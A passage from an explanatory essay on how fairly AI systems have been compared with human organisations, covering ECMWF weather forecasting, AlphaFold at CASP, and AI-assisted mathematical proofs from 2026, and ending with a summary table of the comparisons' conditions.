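An independent comparison reached a different verdict on wind. Kocsis and Baran compared both ensembles with measurements from 9,246 weather stations around the world between July and November 2025. They used a standard score for ensembles, where lower is better:

score = average distance from the observation − ½ × average distance between forecasts

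Suppose an ensemble has two members, which predict winds of 4 and 8 metres per second, and the actual wind is 7. The forecasts miss by 3 and 1, an average of 2. Two members drawn at random, with repeats allowed, also differ by 2 on average. The score is the average miss minus half the average difference, or 2 − 1 = 1. Without this subtraction, understating an ensemble's uncertainty could improve its score.

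The physics system was substantially better on this score at every range from one to 15 days. Part of the reason may be its finer grid, with points about 9 km apart instead of 30 km. On a square grid, a station can be up to 6 km from the nearest point at the finer spacing and up to 21 km at the coarser one. The centre's advisers had found the AI ahead on wind, but especially over Europe and flat ground, so the choice of stations could also have affected the result.

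When Kocsis and Baran used past errors to correct both systems' forecasts, most of the gap disappeared, although the physics system kept a lead at short range. This comparison is arguably more relevant to organisations, since a weather service can correct a forecast before publishing it.

The AI also depends on the centre for its data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that AI weather models mostly rely on two of the centre's products for both training and forecasting. These are ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, and the physics system's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which gives the AI its starting point. An AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics forecast, but that figure excludes the energy used to produce these data.

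A fault in 2025 showed how closely the AI depends on the centre's physics system. The centre updated that system, which changed the soil-moisture figures the AI started from. Because the AI had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain, it began to predict patches of rain far from any real weather system. The centre called the problem "Rain Pox" and fixed it by correcting the starting data and retraining the model (ECMWF, 2026).

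The AI therefore beat the centre's physics system on most measures at one stage of the work, but it did not beat the centre as a whole. The centre then adopted the AI and, by the argument from available tools, could no longer lose to it. ECMWF upgraded both systems together in May 2026, so the 2025 scores describe versions that it has since replaced.

### Protein laboratories

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well researchers can predict these shapes. The organisers publish the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the shapes found by experiment.

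A common measure is the global distance test, which checks how many amino acids a prediction places close to their true positions:

score = average of the percentages placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If a prediction places 60% of the chain within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of it within 8, it scores about 84.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14 and won by a wide margin. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median score of 92.4. A companion paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, puts AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone at 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

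The conditions were better than in most of these cases. Everyone received the same sequences, nobody could look up the answers, and leading laboratories took part because they cared about the result. But the other groups also used software, including neural networks, and DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as a "human" group, which allowed its staff to intervene. Jumper and colleagues later improved the system so that it did equally well without intervention. The 2020 result is best read as a company laboratory using AI to beat academic laboratories that used their own software, rather than as AI beating people. DeepMind also had far more money than most of its rivals.

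DeepMind's lead over other laboratories didn't last, because it published AlphaFold in 2021. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 contest, but nearly all the leading groups used AlphaFold in some form (Callaway, *After AlphaFold*, 2022). One of the most successful groups improved the results mainly by generating more predictions. In *AFsample* (2023), Wallner generated about 6,000 per protein complex instead of the usual 25, which raised average quality from 0.41 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

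AI's success with proteins did not immediately carry over to RNA, a related molecule that also folds. In 2022, the best groups at predicting RNA structures did not use deep learning, and groups that used it did significantly worse (Das, Kretsch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15*). Groups of human experts, who could use software, still ranked highest for RNA and DNA in 2024. At least for the systems of those years, beating the best laboratories at one task was therefore poor evidence of how AI would perform on a related one.

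### Problems that defeated a profession

Three proofs released within a month in the autumn of 2026 set AI against much larger groups:

- The Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture in effect limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).
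- VP ≠ VNP. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Shortcuts make determinants of large tables easy to compute. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that permanents have no comparable shortcut, a question open since the late 1970s. Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
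- The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined. OpenAI released a proof on 26 October, as Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

The grading is about as strong as it can be. Software has checked versions of all three proofs. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Rubinstein's separate checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. A committee of five outside experts also examined and accepted the Yang–Mills proof.

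The proofs are therefore correct, and no human organisation had found them. Using them to measure how AI compares with the mathematical profession is much harder, because a list of open problems contains only problems people have failed to solve.

Suppose two competitors each have an independent 50% chance of solving any of 100 problems. The first solves about 50. The second then tries the remaining 50 and solves about 25. On those remaining problems, the second competitor leads by about 25 to 0, although the two are equally good. If they had gone in the opposite order, the first would have led by about the same score.

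This can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis remained open through 167 years of attempts rather than one. But those years don't measure how much work mathematicians did. Mathematicians may avoid a famous problem because they could spend a career on it and have nothing to show for it. The profession also has no director who could assign 500 people to the problem. Nobody knows what an institute with a budget like Anthropic's would have achieved if it had concentrated on it.

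Companies can also choose which results to announce. If an AI system tries 300 open problems and solves three, announcing only those three makes it look far more reliable than it is. A tester would need a list of every serious attempt, including failures, and what each one cost. Three major proofs in a month are still strong evidence that AI can solve problems beyond the reach of existing human organisations, though they don't show how often it succeeds.

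The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the research it relied on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Mathematicians also rely on earlier work, and they had access to the same published research, so the proof is fair evidence that the AI went further from that starting point than anyone else had. It is not evidence that the AI could have developed the whole field, which is also part of what a research community does.

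### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge guided the approach until, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The competitor was therefore AI with human guidance for at least part of the work.

Counting Alpöge's hours wouldn't settle how much that guidance mattered, because one suggestion from a mathematician might save an AI months of wasted effort, while weeks of suggestions might make no difference. The direct test would be to see how a version of the model trained before the proof appeared does on the same problem, with the same budget but without Alpöge.

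Alpöge almost certainly could not have proved the hypothesis without Claude, since no mathematician had proved it by other means. Human guidance may also have been essential, but one successful collaboration can't show whether it was.

Anthropic as a whole could also be treated as the competitor, since it trained the model, employed the mathematician and paid for the computing. On that view, an organisation using AI beat a profession that had worked on the problem mostly without it. This is a result about organisations, which is different from showing that an AI system outperforms them. VP ≠ VNP is better evidence that an AI system can do so, because AI wrote the proofs and two companies' systems succeeded. If the companies worked independently, the second success also makes luck a less likely explanation.

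### What remains open

Several of the most famous problems were still unsolved in late November 2026, including P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap". According to a Yam News report that month, OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures, so its systems had evidently made progress on them.

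Human organisations haven't solved these problems either, so the problems don't count in their favour, but they do show that AI can't yet solve every problem its developers choose. For example, between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit (Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*).

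Open problems could provide a fairer test if someone fixed the list in advance. Mathematicians could choose 100 problems from different fields, including new ones that nobody has worked on for long, and give them to institutes and AI systems at the same time. Each side would record its attempts and costs, and software would check the proofs. The institutes would need separate groups working with and without AI, since many mathematicians now use it.

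### The cases side by side

The table sets each case against five conditions of a fair comparison.

| Case | Unit of comparison | Best opponent? | Budget | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative ideas, 2026 | AI teams against human teams | No, volunteers from university lists | 12 minutes per problem for people, with no matching of costs | Six short problems | Blind raters, but nobody tried the ideas |
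| ICPC, 2025 | AI alone against teams of three | The best student teams, but no professionals | Same five hours, unequal computing | 12 new problems of one kind | Only fully correct programs counted |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | AI alone against teams of four or five | No, every team lacked some specialists | Less than one working hour per problem for people | 23 problems, unlike the full benchmark | Known answers |
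| Weather, 2025 | AI that starts from the centre's data against the centre's physics system | Yes, on most measures | AI much cheaper per forecast, leaving out shared data | The centre's real work | Observed weather |
| CASP, 2020 | A company with its AI against laboratories with theirs | Yes, among those that entered | Same deadlines, unequal money | Proteins with unpublished shapes | Experiments and independent assessors |
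| Mathematical proofs, 2026 | AI with human guidance for the Riemann hypothesis, AI-written proofs for VP ≠ VNP | The whole profession, but no single organisation | Unknown on both sides | Problems that people had already failed to solve | Machine-checked proofs |
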